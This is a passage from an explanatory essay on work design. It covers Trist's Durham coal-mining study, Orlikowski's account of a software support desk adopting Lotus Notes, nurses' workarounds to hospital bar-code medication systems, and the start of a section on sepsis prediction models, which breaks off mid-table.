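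The composite panel still had a specification. Its agreement set a fixed minimum wage, an allowance for extra tasks and a piece rate that accounted for 42% of possible earnings. Management and the union took a year to negotiate it, and the talks might have failed without support from higher up. Safety rules and the hours for raising coal also stayed in force. Scrapping the job boundaries but keeping the 14 paynotes would probably not have produced the same recovery, because the fillers would still have had no reason to care what happened to the pullers.

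### How much of the difference came from the organisation

Output per man was 51% higher on the composite face, but the two faces differed in geology and haulage. The composite face had 26 inches of coal mixed with six inches of stone, while the conventional face had 21 inches of coal with an inch and a half of stone. The conventional face also had less effective haulage. Trist and colleagues therefore estimated what each face could have produced at full efficiency and compared its actual output with that estimate.

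The composite face reached 95% of its potential. The conventional face reached 67% with no allowance for its haulage problems, and 78% with full allowance. Adjusting for the seams therefore reduces the composite face's lead from 51% to about 42%, and adding the full haulage allowance reduces it to about 22%. The last figure may be too low, because the conventional pit's habit of taking men off repairs had contributed to the haulage problems. But the seam had also outgrown the haulage system, which was hardly the face workers' fault. In his 1981 summary of the study, Trist gave the lead as 25% and called the faces similar in every respect except work organisation. His percentage is reasonable, but he overstated the similarity, since the seams and haulage also differed.

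Before seeing the results, managers at the conventional pit had commended the seam as a normal, well-established operation. Afterwards they explained the results by saying that its faces were near the end of their lives, so nobody had invested much in them. Some months later the researchers visited newer faces in the same seam, and their findings partly supported this explanation. There were fewer stoppages from outside, and the fillers were still leaving coal behind, though less of it and less often.

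The adjustments did not account for every difference. The composite men had chosen their own teammates, and may have left out poor attenders. Absence among all face workers at the composite pit averaged 12%, so part of the gap between 20.0% and 8.2% may be due to differences between the pits. Managers at the composite pit also planned to get half of its coal from two composite panels that employed a fifth of its face workers, which gave them a strong reason to keep those panels supplied with tubs.

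The pay scheme is harder to classify. Trist and colleagues treat shared pay as part of composite working, which is fair for judging whether the whole package performed better. But pay could also explain the difference in performance, and a comparison of two faces cannot separate its effect from that of freedom to organise the work.

The researchers compared one conventional face with one composite face, and they expected the best conventional faces to outperform the worst composite ones. They claimed to have established the direction of the effect but not its size.

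### Two composite teams in the same pit

The second comparison held pay constant by looking at two adjacent composite panels in the same pit, with the same equipment, haulage and pay agreement. Over time their teams had organised themselves differently. On No. 1 panel, the men divided into a team for each face, and each man tended to keep to one main task and one workplace. On No. 2 panel, the composite face in the first comparison, two groups of 20 swapped shifts every fortnight, and men moved freely between tasks and faces.

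Both teams did well. Over 20 months they lost 12.5 of 730 scheduled cycles between them, and both produced about 5.3 tons per man per shift. No. 2 panel consistently extracted two or three percentage points more of the available coal, but this was only 20 or 30 tons a week.

Conditions worsened in the last five months. The coal became thinner and the stone thicker, and management ordered a deeper cut to keep production up. Each filler had to move 17.5 tons per shift, in less time, and earned no bonus for stone. The rate of one-day absences doubled on No. 1 panel but hardly changed on No. 2.

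Trist and colleagues attribute this to how the teams handled delays. Men on No. 1 panel felt that each shift should clear any backlog it inherited, however hard that was. Men on No. 2 panel had worked all the shifts and knew what each could reasonably manage, so they let the backlog run for two or three shifts. They also cut back their own rotation when the roof got bad, and kept the most experienced men on cutting and pulling. No written rule required rotation, so they did not need permission to suspend it.

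The two panels had the same pay agreement, so pay cannot explain the difference between them. But their output differed only slightly, even though No. 1 panel had partly returned to giving each man one task. Most of the advantage over the conventional face therefore seems to have come from what the two composite panels had in common, which was shared pay, several skills per man and the habit of carrying on with the next job. Free rotation appears mainly to have helped the men cope better with strain.

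The authors say that the gap in output was too regular to be chance. This regularity shows a lasting difference between two groups of 41 men, but something other than the way the work was organised might have caused it. The panels were also not independent. According to the 1963 book on the research, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, 16 of the 20 men on one of No. 1 panel's faces had worked as substitutes on No. 2 panel and knew something of its system. If anything, this would have made the teams more alike.

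The evidence for how delays spread is stronger than any estimate of the value of composite working. The researchers observed men on the conventional face spending a quarter of their time on work that other groups had created, and that finding does not depend on what happened at the neighbouring pit.

### Why so few pits copied it

The Tavistock team reported its results to the National Coal Board in 1958. According to Trist, the Board did not dispute them, but it was closing uneconomic pits and negotiating a national agreement on mechanised work, and it did not want to upset the union. The Durham miners sent the report to their national executive, and the Tavistock heard nothing back. Mumford, in *Socio-Technical Design*, adds that the union disliked group working because it negotiated wages based on the traditional jobs. Several coalfields had composite agreements in the mid-1950s, but the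 industry regarded them only as wage settlements.

Group working could collapse quickly even where it had begun to spread. In the East Midlands, teams of 20 to 25 men used a newer, continuous method of mining with high output, and managers had started to extend the system to six pits. The regional union then won special pay for the men who operated the new machines. Other classes of worker received bonuses too, and within a year or two the conventional system was back. Changing the pay was enough to break up the teams, which is another reason to think that composite working depended on shared pay.

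Supervisors and managers also stood to lose by it. At the composite pit, one of the three overmen was no longer needed, and some deputies felt their jobs had vanished, although most found a new role in keeping the face supplied. The manager meant it as praise when remarking, "I don't know that I have these faces in my pit," but not every manager would enjoy having so little to do with them.

Something similar happened at a textile company in Ahmedabad, India, where weavers took charge of groups of looms in 1953. Mumford writes that the old methods had returned by 1963 because new managers were reluctant to give up power. Trist, however, says that the sheds with ordinary looms slipped back, while those with automatic looms kept both the groups and their high performance. The leader of the local textile union told him that other mills had not copied the idea because their owners did not want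 to share power. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, likewise distinguish the miners' group work from modern teamwork by who has the power to define how people work together.

Mumford's history of the wider movement gives more weight to the labour market. In the 1970s industry was expanding and firms were afraid of losing staff, so better jobs seemed worth paying for. Sweden had between 500 and 1,000 projects by 1973. In the 1980s firms wanted to cut costs and came to see socio-technical projects as expensive and risky. Car makers turned to lean production, which kept some teamwork and multi-skilling but coordinated the work by standardising it. Mumford, an advocate of the socio-technical approach, thought lean production made work faster and more stressful.

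A sceptic could treat the car makers' decision to specify more as a market test, because they had competitors, whereas the nationalised Coal Board could ignore a more productive method. That decision counts against the claim that looser specification is better everywhere. It counts less against the Durham findings, because a car plant can control most of its working conditions, while miners have to work with the roof and seam they find.

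### Trying the rule at a Norwegian yard

Composite working preceded the theory, but at the offshore yard mentioned earlier, Ravn started with the theory and used minimal critical specification as the method for redesigning the work. The yard had trouble getting materials to its installation crews. The warehouse could take 48 hours to respond to an order, so people ordered parts weeks early and stored them wherever there was space. Crews then spent a lot of time searching for them, and some parts never turned up.

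Researchers and company staff drafted only a general scheme. The warehouse would pack everything for one job as a kit and deliver it within four hours, and transport would run to fixed drop-off points on a timetable. They left each department to work out how to do its part. At a workshop of 25 people, including the researchers, four groups representing the main stages of the flow looked for faults in the scheme and rewrote their own sections. Each group checked its changes with the stages before and after it. Because both sides of every handover were in the room, the groups did not have to put all the practical details into words.

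Sixteen people reviewed the results 10 to 11 months later. The warehouse was handling orders in two hours on average, fewer parts were lying about, and installation crews had more room to work. Transport staff, who had expected the scheme to fail, found that it ran more smoothly than the old one. But the crane was sometimes a bottleneck, and people wanted stronger planning for holidays and busy periods, so the original scheme had perhaps specified too little in these areas.

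This is weaker evidence than the Durham study. Many of those who judged the scheme had a stake in it, construction managers had gathered the feedback beforehand, and there was no second yard for comparison. Norwegian law and collective agreements also meant that the yard's unions already had a say in how work was reorganised, an advantage the Durham pits lacked. The yard's main aim was higher productivity, and by its own measures productivity had not risen enough. Several participants thought it was too early to tell, and Ravn declines to guess whether the gain would come later.

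## A software support desk: two years of changes nobody had planned

The planners at the Norwegian yard left gaps in their scheme on purpose. In 1992, managers at an American software company only wanted to replace a bad database and had no theory about leaving a design incomplete. Over the next two years, they and their staff used the replacement to change who did which work, how colleagues helped each other and how newcomers learned the job. Wanda Orlikowski's *Evolving with Notes* (1995) describes how one change led to the next.

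Orlikowski uses the pseudonym Zeta for the company, which had about 1,000 employees and sold programs for analysing business data. Its customer support department in Massachusetts had grown from 10 specialists in 1990 to 50 by 1994. Customers could build their own applications on Zeta's products, so they might ring about an almost unlimited range of problems. A typical problem took several hours of research.

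The old database was little help with this. At first specialists filled in paper forms, which an assistant typed up because only one person could write to the database at a time. Later each specialist had a personal copy, and a program merged the copies overnight. Searching was still very slow, and one manager reckoned that about half of all calls never got into the system. People walked round the office asking whether a client had rung that day.

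In January 1992 Zeta bought Lotus Notes, a "groupware" product that let people share databases and messages. A developer, a support manager and several specialists designed a call-tracking system in Notes and tested it with one half of the department, then the other. By the end of the year the company had adopted it. Orlikowski did her fieldwork from July to December 1994. She interviewed 37 people, 20 of them specialists, for 60 to 90 minutes each. She also sat with specialists while they took calls, and read the records and manuals.

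### What the managers planned and what followed

The managers wanted specialists to record every step they took on a call, as they took it. The old records held little more than a problem and a solution. In one sample record from the new system, four people make entries on a customer's question over five days. The first consults a colleague, the second asks someone else to take the call, and the third searches the database and finds nothing. The fourth finds the answer but cannot reach the customer, so she leaves it in the record for whoever picks up the phone next.

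Specialists spent time writing all this down, but they got it back when they searched for earlier cases. One specialist found a record that exactly matched her error message, but the notes were useless. Annoyed, she looked up the author and found her own name. Her colleagues retold the story as a lesson. The database grew from about 4,000 records to 35,000 in two years, and specialists estimated that searching it alone could resolve 35% to 75% of calls, depending on the product.

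Orlikowski sorts the later changes into planned ones, which managers intended before they acted, and emergent ones, which arose out of using the system.

| Change | Type | Who started it | What it built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording each step of a call | Planned | Managers | The new software |
| Using the records to allocate and assess work | Planned | Managers | Complete, current records |
| Pairing junior specialists with senior "partners" | Emergent | Managers | Calls that people could see and transfer on screen |
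| Intermediaries who reassign stalled calls | Emergent | Managers | Problems with the partner scheme |
| Offering help before anyone asks | Emergent | Specialists | Access to colleagues' open calls |
| Extending the system to overseas offices | Planned | Managers | Success in the American office |
| Linking it to systems for tracking bugs | Planned | Support department and system designers | The same software design |
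| A training database | Emergent | Senior specialists | The stock of recorded calls |
| Technical notes for the rest of the company | Emergent | Specialists and technical staff | Knowledge in the records |

The dependence is clearest with the partners and intermediaries. Under the old arrangement, whoever took a call kept it. Once managers could see every open call and reassign it, they put the junior specialists on the phones and gave each a senior partner to take the hard calls. But the juniors held on to their calls. Some did not want to burden their partners, and others wanted to prove themselves or thought they would learn less by passing a problem on. The managers then made one senior specialist in each group an intermediary, who looked through the calls during the day and reassigned those that had stalled.

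In 1992 the designers had no reason to specify an intermediary, because the reluctance she dealt with appeared only after the partner scheme began. This is an example of Cherns's principle of incompletion.

"Emergent" is a slightly awkward word for the intermediary scheme, which managers thought up and announced. *An Improvisational Model for Change Management*, by Orlikowski and Hofman, later divided the changes into three types. Anticipated changes happen as intended, emergent changes arise along the way, and people introduce opportunity-based changes deliberately in response to an event, an opening or a breakdown. The intermediary scheme is an opportunity-based change. The specialists' habit of helping each other unasked is emergent in the stricter sense, since nobody decided on it.

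### How an improvisation became a rule

That habit began when specialists looked through their colleagues' open calls, recognised problems they had met before and added suggestions. The practice spread until, as one specialist put it, "everybody snoops on the calls." Managers read the same records to assess performance, and could see who had offered help and how good it was. They took this as a sign of how well people worked together, so helping a colleague came to count in appraisals.

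The training database developed in a similar way. A few senior specialists picked out solved problems and set them as exercises for new staff. The software sent each step a trainee took to a mentor, who could intervene if the trainee was going wrong. New specialists began taking customers' calls after five or six weeks instead of the usual eight. Mentors also used the exercises to teach them to write records that other people could use.

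Managers sometimes improvised too. Zeta's western region wanted to know why its clients were calling, so a support manager spent 20 minutes a week marking the relevant calls and faxing them over. When the region complained that the faxes were illegible, the manager emailed a file instead. Other departments also wanted access to the records. The support managers gave it to a few individuals they trusted, and a warning in red was added to the user guide that anyone whose use of the records harmed the department would lose access immediately.

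Other improvisations never became rules. Specialists knew that a recorded solution might be wrong, so they looked for several calls with the same answer, or for a note that the customer had confirmed it. They also learned the codes that identified each record's author, and they trusted colleagues who wrote at length. Senior specialists urged the juniors to make these checks, but fewer and fewer did. Under pressure to answer quickly, some gave a customer four possible fixes and hoped that one would work.

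The changes did not follow a single path from a specialist's idea to official policy, and managers started about half of them. In all the successful changes, somebody could see what other people were doing and was in a position to act on it. When specialists kept their notes on scraps of paper, a clever way of solving a problem usually stayed with one person. Zeta also had developers in the same division who could alter the software, which many departments would not have.

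### The same records exposed the staff

Managers could see when a specialist had too many open calls and take her off the phones for a while. They could also see how she had handled each problem, whom she had asked and how long she had taken. They added the quality of people's records to the criteria for assessing them.

A few specialists felt closely watched, and one worried that managers would start judging them by volume alone. They compared their totals with their colleagues', and some went home wondering what was wrong with them that day. Many were careful about what they wrote. Most came to accept the monitoring, partly because managers used the figures to argue for more staff. The strongest performers rather liked it, and one called the database "my brag record."

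The managers recognized the danger when it came from other departments. They refused those departments full access because the records were work in progress, and a salesperson might blame a specialist for a wrong first guess. A manager from another department reported that people had begun using data in the linked bug-tracking systems to blame each other.

Orlikowski thinks a more hierarchical and competitive department would have had serious trouble with this kind of monitoring. The monitoring could also have harmed the improvising there. If specialists expect blame for their false starts, they will leave them out of the record, and colleagues won't be able to see what has already failed.

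### How far one success can be trusted

The department kept no formal measures of productivity. A manager said that calls had risen from 500 or 600 a month to about 1,200 within a year, although staff had not doubled, and that the department could not have coped without the system. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether the new calls were as difficult as the old ones or whether customers got better answers. Half of all calls closed within a day, but this is even weaker evidence of improvement because the manager who gave the figure did not know the earlier proportion.

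Staff approval is also weak evidence of change. Vandenbosch and Ginzberg (1996), in *Lotus Notes and Collaboration*, studied the same product among the professional staff of a large American insurer. Almost everyone was pleased with it, yet they found no evidence that people collaborated any more or less than before. Orlikowski's evidence of change is stronger because she identified particular practices that had not existed in 1992. But Zeta's support staff were already unusually cooperative when the system arrived, and their managers rewarded teamwork and were willing to try things. The software gave the staff new ways to cooperate, but it may do little for people who don't want to.

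Zeta's support specialists found the link to the bug-tracking systems very convenient, because one click passed a fault to the right department. The company's product developers used the same software, but they saw bug tracking as marginal to their real work and had to learn the new system while facing release deadlines. Their old database had also let them search and analyse bugs in any way they liked, which the new system did not, and someone ended up moving data back into the old one to draw graphs. The developers admitted to some benefits, such as more careful records of what they had changed, but the plan to link the departments more closely stalled.

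The results overseas were also disappointing, because the offices there had received the software without the two years of shared habits that made it work in Massachusetts. American specialists complained that colleagues abroad passed on calls without searching the database first, then took days or weeks to answer questions about them.

### The short window after a system arrives

Zeta's record of continual change seems at odds with another of Orlikowski's findings. In *Windows of Opportunity* (1994), she and Marcie Tyre examined how three manufacturing and service organisations adapted new technologies for their operations. Users explored and modified a technology for a fairly brief period after its introduction, then settled into a routine that included the problems they had not yet solved. Further changes came in episodes, when something went wrong or a user discovered a new possibility.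 In a companion article for managers, *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, they reported that effort to adapt a technology often fell dramatically after the first few months.

Their explanation is that people start to take the technology for granted and turn their attention back to production. A shop assistant may find a new ordering screen confusing in the first week. By the third month she avoids the faulty button out of habit and no longer thinks of it as a fault.

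By 1996 Orlikowski was arguing in *Improvising Organizational Transformation Over Time* that change is a constant part of organising, because people keep adjusting their routines as they work. According to AcaWiki's summary, she was responding partly to theories of "punctuated equilibrium", in which long periods of stability alternate with short upheavals. Yet she and Tyre had already found a similar pattern, which they reported again that year in *The episodic process of learning by using* (Tyre and Orlikowski, 1996).

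The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Tyre and Orlikowski wrote about changes to individual technologies, while Orlikowski followed a whole department at Zeta. Tyre and Orlikowski accepted that a whole factory must aim for continuous improvement. Several of the changes at Zeta introduced something new, such as the training database or the bug-tracking systems, and each of these could have opened its own window.

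Zeta may also have changed less steadily than it appears. Orlikowski divides the two years into an initial period of about a year and a later one, but gives no exact dates for most of the changes within them, so they could have come in bursts with quiet months in between. The prompts for change certainly look like those in the earlier research. The juniors' refusal to hand over calls was a surprise that required a response, and the training database came from specialists who noticed a new use for old records.

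Relying on the search had become routine at Zeta too. When the server that ran it failed for two days, newer specialists, who had never done the job without it, came out of their offices not knowing what to do. Longer-serving colleagues wondered why they didn't open the manual.

Some disagreement remains about what counts as a change. A specialist who words her notes a little more carefully each month is adapting all the time, but a researcher who counts only changes to the software will miss this.

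### When to review a new system

If the window usually closes after a few months, a company that waits a year for its first review has probably waited too long. By then, staff will have learned to live with the faults and may not think to mention them. The company would do better to hold the first review within weeks, while people still find things strange, and to keep the developers available until after it, because users discover most of the faults soon after launch.

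Later reviews should be held on a schedule and also after events such as a breakdown, a new product, the arrival of a new group of users or the discovery that people are ignoring a procedure. The managers at Zeta noticed the juniors' reluctance because they read the calls every day. Where nobody keeps such records, somebody will have to ask. In *Exploiting Opportunities*, Tyre and Orlikowski also describe managers at several leading Japanese companies who deliberately used the uneven pace of change. Managers elsewhere seem mostly to let episodes of change happen without making deliberate use of them.

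Leaving a system alone between reviews can make sense. Changing it takes time away from the work, which usually came first at Zeta. The department wanted to publish solved problems for customers to consult, but nobody had time to edit them. Routine also lets people answer the phone without thinking about the software.

The drawback of using a system routinely becomes clear when the system fails. Orlikowski suggests training people to work without it as well as with it. Switching off the search for a practice afternoon would also let managers see what their staff had stopped noticing, without waiting for a server to break.

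## Hospital bar codes: when nurses work around a safety system

A nurse who skips a step can give a patient the wrong drug, and hospitals use bar codes to prevent this. The share of US hospitals using bedside scanning rose from 1.5% in 2002 to 92.6% in 2016, according to *The Impact of Technology on Safe Medicines Use and Pharmacy Practice*. Researchers in several countries have since found nurses using workarounds, which are ways of getting work done that depart from a system's prescribed use.

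### What the scanner checks

In bar-code medication administration, the patient's wristband and the package for each dose have their own bar codes. The nurse logs in, collects the drugs and compares their labels with the patient's electronic medication record. She then scans the drugs and the wristband, and the computer compares them with what the doctor ordered. If everything matches, she gives the drugs and records that she did. If not, the computer beeps or displays a warning, and she must either correct the problem or override the warning and enter a reason.

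The computer detects only codes, not people or tablets. A match protects the patient only if the wristband belongs to the person in the bed and the package contained the tablet in the cup. Lichtner and Dowding (2022), in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, describe how the nurse must ensure this. She confirms the patient's name and date of birth against the wristband, scans the wristband to open the right record, scans the drug against that record, and finishes with one patient before starting the next. All of this must happen before the patient takes the drug.

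### On the ward

Wristbands get soaked, smudged, chewed and cut off. Staff can print replacements, but *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (2024), a study of children's units, found that printers were often a problem. In those units, liquid medicines also ran over the labels and made the codes unreadable, and people took the laptop carts away for other jobs. Some drugs have no code, including many that patients bring from home. In the American hospitals described below, labels reminding staff to scan the bar code covered some of the bar codes.

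Sometimes the scanner will not reach the bed. Hospitals often put the computer on a cart, which may be too big for the room or need to stay plugged into an outlet in the corridor. A nurse can scan the drugs at the cart and carry the scanner in to the patient, but then she cannot see warnings on the computer screen in the corridor. If the patient is in isolation, she has to cover the equipment in plastic, which can interfere with scanning.

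Nurses can officially override the system by recording the dose without a confirming scan and giving a reason. They also use unofficial workarounds. *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025) describes some who left the cart in the corridor and memorised which drugs to give.

### Fifteen workarounds and 31 causes

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known study of these practices. Between 2003 and 2006 the researchers studied five American hospitals, one in the Midwest and four in a single East Coast group. They watched nurses give drugs, interviewed staff, sat in on hospital meetings and analysed the logs of overrides. At the Midwestern hospital they also joined an exercise in which staff tried to list everything that could fail. The mixture of methods was useful because a log can record that a nurse overrode a warning,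 but not that she scanned a code taped to a door frame.

The researchers identified 15 kinds of workaround. In seven, nurses skipped a step, such as scanning the patient. In one, they did the steps in the wrong order, for example by recording a dose before the patient had swallowed it. In the other seven, they changed a step or added one of their own. The researchers also found 31 probable causes, each of which contributed to more than one workaround. Giving a drug without scanning it had 19 possible causes, and slow or awkward scanning contributed to 14 of the 15 workarounds.

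The logs covered just over 300,000 doses at the four East Coast hospitals in December 2005. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of drugs and 4.2% of patient identifications. These percentages are of all doses and identifications, and they include codes that nurses could not scan, so they don't measure how often nurses ignored warnings. In more than three-quarters of the drug overrides, the nurse reported a scanning failure without saying whether the code or the scanner was at fault. A missing or unreadable wristband accounted for about 60% of the patient overrides.

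The logs also miss workarounds that involve no override. Koppel and colleagues did not measure how often each workaround happened or how many patients it harmed, so they list only possible errors.

### From a chewed wristband to the wrong patient

Koppel and colleagues found spare patient bar codes on belt rings, door frames, supply cupboards and the scanner itself, and some nurses wore them up their sleeves. A nurse might print a spare because a patient has chewed his wristband and the scanner cannot read it. Suppose she keeps it on a belt ring with codes for five other patients, and on a busy evening she scans Mr Ahmed's code while treating Mr Baker. The computer checks Mr Ahmed's drug against Mr Ahmed's record and reports a match, so she gives the drug to Mr Baker.

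Scanning the spare code leaves the same log entry as a correct scan, so a manager who checks scanning rates will find nothing wrong. If she had overridden the wristband scan instead, the log would at least have shown that nobody had scanned the patient.

In the second example, a doctor orders 200 mg of a drug, and the pharmacy sends four 50 mg tablets in separate packages. The nurse is supposed to scan all four, but they look identical, so she scans one of them four times. If one of the other packages contains a 100 mg tablet, the computer doesn't detect the error and the patient gets 250 mg. If a manufacturer makes a 200 mg tablet, stocking it would remove the reason for the workaround.

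### Do the systems prevent errors?

The main evidence that bar codes reduce medication errors is a before-and-after study by Poon and colleagues (2010), *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*. Observers at an American academic hospital watched about 14,000 doses on wards with and without the system. Errors other than bad timing fell from 11.5% of doses to 6.8%, and those that could have caused harm fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. However, the hospital introduced scanning together with an electronic medication record, so the study cannot separate their effects. The researchers also did not assign wards to the system at random.

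Other estimates from the period varied widely. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008) cited reductions of 65% to 86%, while *Bar code technology and medication administration error* (Young, Slebodnik and Sands, 2010) reviewed the research and found no clear reduction.

Later evidence is fairly encouraging when nurses do scan. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* (Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues, 2021) examined a Dutch hospital that introduced scanning along with machines that pack single doses. The overall error rate fell only from 19.5% to 15.8%, but potentially harmful errors fell from 3.0% to 0.3%, and the remaining potentially harmful errors all involved drugs nobody had scanned. This study had no comparison group either.

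The harm workarounds do is harder to measure. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, observed 5,793 doses in Dutch hospitals and found workarounds in about two-thirds of them. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of an error were about three times as high when there was a workaround. But 78% of the errors were omitted doses, which a scanner that checks for a match cannot prevent by itself. Rushing may also make nurses more likely both to skip a scan and to make a mistake. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020), based on the same observations, found that workarounds were considerably more common on the evening round than in the morning.

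Staff may also not use a system once it is installed. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* (2025) followed five wards in a London hospital group for 16 months and covered 613,868 doses. Nurses scanned 67% of drugs on one ward and 5.6% on the busiest, where they had nearly stopped using the scanner. In Britain, it is still unclear when the technology raises or lowers errors. *The impact of Barcode Medication Administration on Patient Safety* (Mahmoud, 2025) describes a study that is testing 13 possible explanations.

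### Sorting the workarounds

In *Theory of Workarounds*, Alter (2014) drew on about 300 articles to explain how workarounds arise in any kind of organisation. Alter defines a workaround as a change people make to an existing way of working to get past an obstacle to a goal, whether the organisation's or their own. Under this definition, a nurse who forgets to scan is not using a workaround.

In Alter's account, a person who notices an obstacle thinks of ways past it and weighs their effort, benefits and risks, including the risk of being noticed. The person then chooses one or drops the idea. The consequences may fall on somebody else. The account explains the appeal of the spare wristband code, which takes one printout to make, saves trouble on every round and leaves nothing unusual in the log.

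The theory is hard to test, because Alter shaped it to fit the examples and found no accounts of workarounds that people had considered and rejected. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, note that researchers have used the word "workaround" to mean different things. But Alter usefully separates what people are trying to achieve from what their workaround does. The aims range from making up for missing software features to pretending to comply, and the effects include keeping the work going and creating hazards.

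The most important reasons nurses work around bar code systems are to make up for a gap in the design and to save effort. Either kind of workaround can defeat a safety protection, though this is usually a side effect.

| Workaround | Usual aim | What happens to the check |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a wristband that has come off, after confirming the patient's identity | Repair a gap | It survives |
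| Giving half of a 20 mg tablet for a 10 mg order and recording why | Repair a gap | The nurse has to check the dose herself |
| Giving an urgent drug before the order reaches the computer | Repair a gap | The computer cannot make it |
| Scanning one of four packages four times | Save effort | It fails for three packages |
| Carrying several patients' scanned drugs on one cart | Save effort | Drugs can go to the wrong patient |

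A workaround can be unsafe even when the nurse means well. Koppel and colleagues found no malicious workarounds, and some nurses muted the alarms so that patients could sleep.

### The case against leaving it to the nurse

The Durham miners could adjust their work without having to notice a hidden mistake, because everyone at the coal face could see coal lying in the way. But a nurse about to give a drug to the wrong patient usually believes she has the right patient. The scan is there to test that belief, so if she may skip it whenever she feels sure, the hospital loses the check in the cases it was meant for.

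Experience may not teach a nurse that skipping scans is risky. Over a year at the four East Coast hospitals, about four in every thousand scans produced a mismatch warning that apparently led the user to change the drug, the patient or something else. At that rate, a nurse who never scanned would rarely miss a useful warning, and some of the errors she failed to catch would do no visible harm. She could reasonably conclude that scanning was a waste of time.

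The same problem occurs outside hospitals. Alter cites a telephone switching station where staff had disabled the battery power warnings because of false alarms. When the mains supply failed, nobody was warned, and the breakdown that followed grounded flights for 85,000 passengers. Socio-technical designers who want to let people adjust a system have to accept that they may remove a safeguard.

### The case for treating it as a fault report

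The staff at the switching station were wrong to disable the warnings, but they had found a real fault in the alarms, which kept going off for no reason. Many hospital workarounds expose faults too. For *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice* (2021), Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues watched 44 nurses give 884 drugs in a Norwegian hospital. The nurses did not scan 259 of the drugs (29%), but 196 of those had no bar code. They scanned 91% of the drugs that had one.

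Telling these nurses to scan more carefully would have achieved little. The tablets needed codes, which meant changing how staff filled the drawers, because some had left the labels off at that stage. Similarly, one group of the American hospitals had to replace failing batteries throughout. Koppel and colleagues argue that following a safety policy should nearly always be easier than working around it. This is sometimes possible. *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology* (2026) reports that pharmacists in a children's hospital said scanning could save time by replacing a colleague's manual check.

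Designers could find some of these faults before installation. Alter (2015), in *A Workaround Design System for Anticipating, Designing, and/or Preventing Workarounds*, proposes methods for doing so but accepts that nobody can anticipate every workaround. Hospitals had decades of warning about some of these faults, but a review of 11 studies, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025), still lists missing and unusable codes among the barriers.

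A workaround is useful as a fault report only if someone with the authority to act can see it. *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms* finds that workarounds can become official practice or lead to a redesign if the organisation has a way of dealing with them. The London hospitals collected a reason for every missed scan, but "barcode unreadable" was the first choice on the menu, and busy nurses seem to have picked it whatever the cause. Scanning spare wristband codes is worse because it leaves no entry to investigate.

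On one London ward, a senior nurse ran a campaign that combined feedback and some friendly competition with discussions of what was stopping people from scanning. Drug scanning there rose from under 20% to over 55%, while on a similar ward it fell to about 10%. The figures don't isolate the effect of each part of the campaign. Competing for the highest scanning rate could also tempt people to use spare codes, although there is no sign in the study that this happened.

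### When to allow a workaround

The objection and the reply are about different decisions, because the nurse has to decide whether to give this dose now and the hospital has to decide what to change before the next round. A design fault is a good reason to repair the system, but it does not make an unchecked dose any safer in the meantime.

For the nurse's decision, Lichtner and Dowding suggest asking whether the workaround still lets her complete every verification step. If it does, the objection is weak, and the hospital can leave the method to her. This is close to minimal critical specification, since the hospital requires her to confirm the patient and the drug but doesn't dictate where the wristband must be. However, their paper is conceptual and has no data on how well the improvised checks work. If a workaround removes a check, the objection is right in ordinary circumstances. In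 an emergency, waiting for a scanner may be more dangerous than going without one, so the hospital needs an agreed way to proceed and record what happened.

Nurses also need discretion because the computer's records can be wrong. If a doctor enters an order in the wrong patient's record, every code will match, and a nurse who relies only on the scanner will give the drug. Lichtner and Dowding cite a nurse who recognised such orders because she knew her patients.

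Hospitals therefore have good reason to make it easy for a nurse to stop a dose that the computer has approved, and harder to give one that it has rejected. The difficulty should depend on the type of warning. On four of the London wards, nurses changed what they were doing after 82% of warnings about the wrong patient's wristband, but after only 37% of warnings overall. Some of the rest were false alarms, since the system could issue a warning when a nurse used two 2.5 mg tablets to make up a 5 mg dose. Removing such warnings would make nurses less used to dismissing them.

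## Sepsis alerts: prediction models that depend on the ward

Besides bar-code scanners, which check whether two codes match, many hospitals use software that estimates what is about to happen to a patient. Models that predict sepsis are a common example. Staff may not learn for hours whether a warning was right.

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection, in which inflammation spreads through the body and organs begin to fail. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it. Treatment works best early, but the early signs are vague, and doctors may struggle to tell which patients can go home with antibiotics and which need intensive care. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

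### From a patient's record to an alert

Epic Systems, which sells electronic patient records to hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model takes items from a patient's record, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. A formula called logistic regression turns the total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of −3 gives about 5%. Developers find the weights by fitting the formula to data from past patients, each labelled as having had sepsis or not. The software recalculates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes.

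Doctors have no single agreed definition of sepsis, so the labels are harder to get right than the arithmetic. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that specialists who reviewed the same cases often disagreed about which patients had sepsis. Epic used billing codes to define it. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* called that definition imprecise, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. A sepsis model's reported accuracy therefore measures agreement with the definition its developer chose.

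Someone must also choose the score at which the software alerts staff. A lower threshold catches more cases but interrupts staff more often. The best setting depends partly on how many alerts the staff can handle, which the developer of a model for hundreds of hospitals cannot know. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, the team behind a sepsis tool decided that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour, and it considered that limit when it set the threshold.

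### Seven false alarms for each case found

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's first model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The stays dated from December 2018 to October 2019, and the threshold was a score of 6. The paper's figures give this table:

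| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
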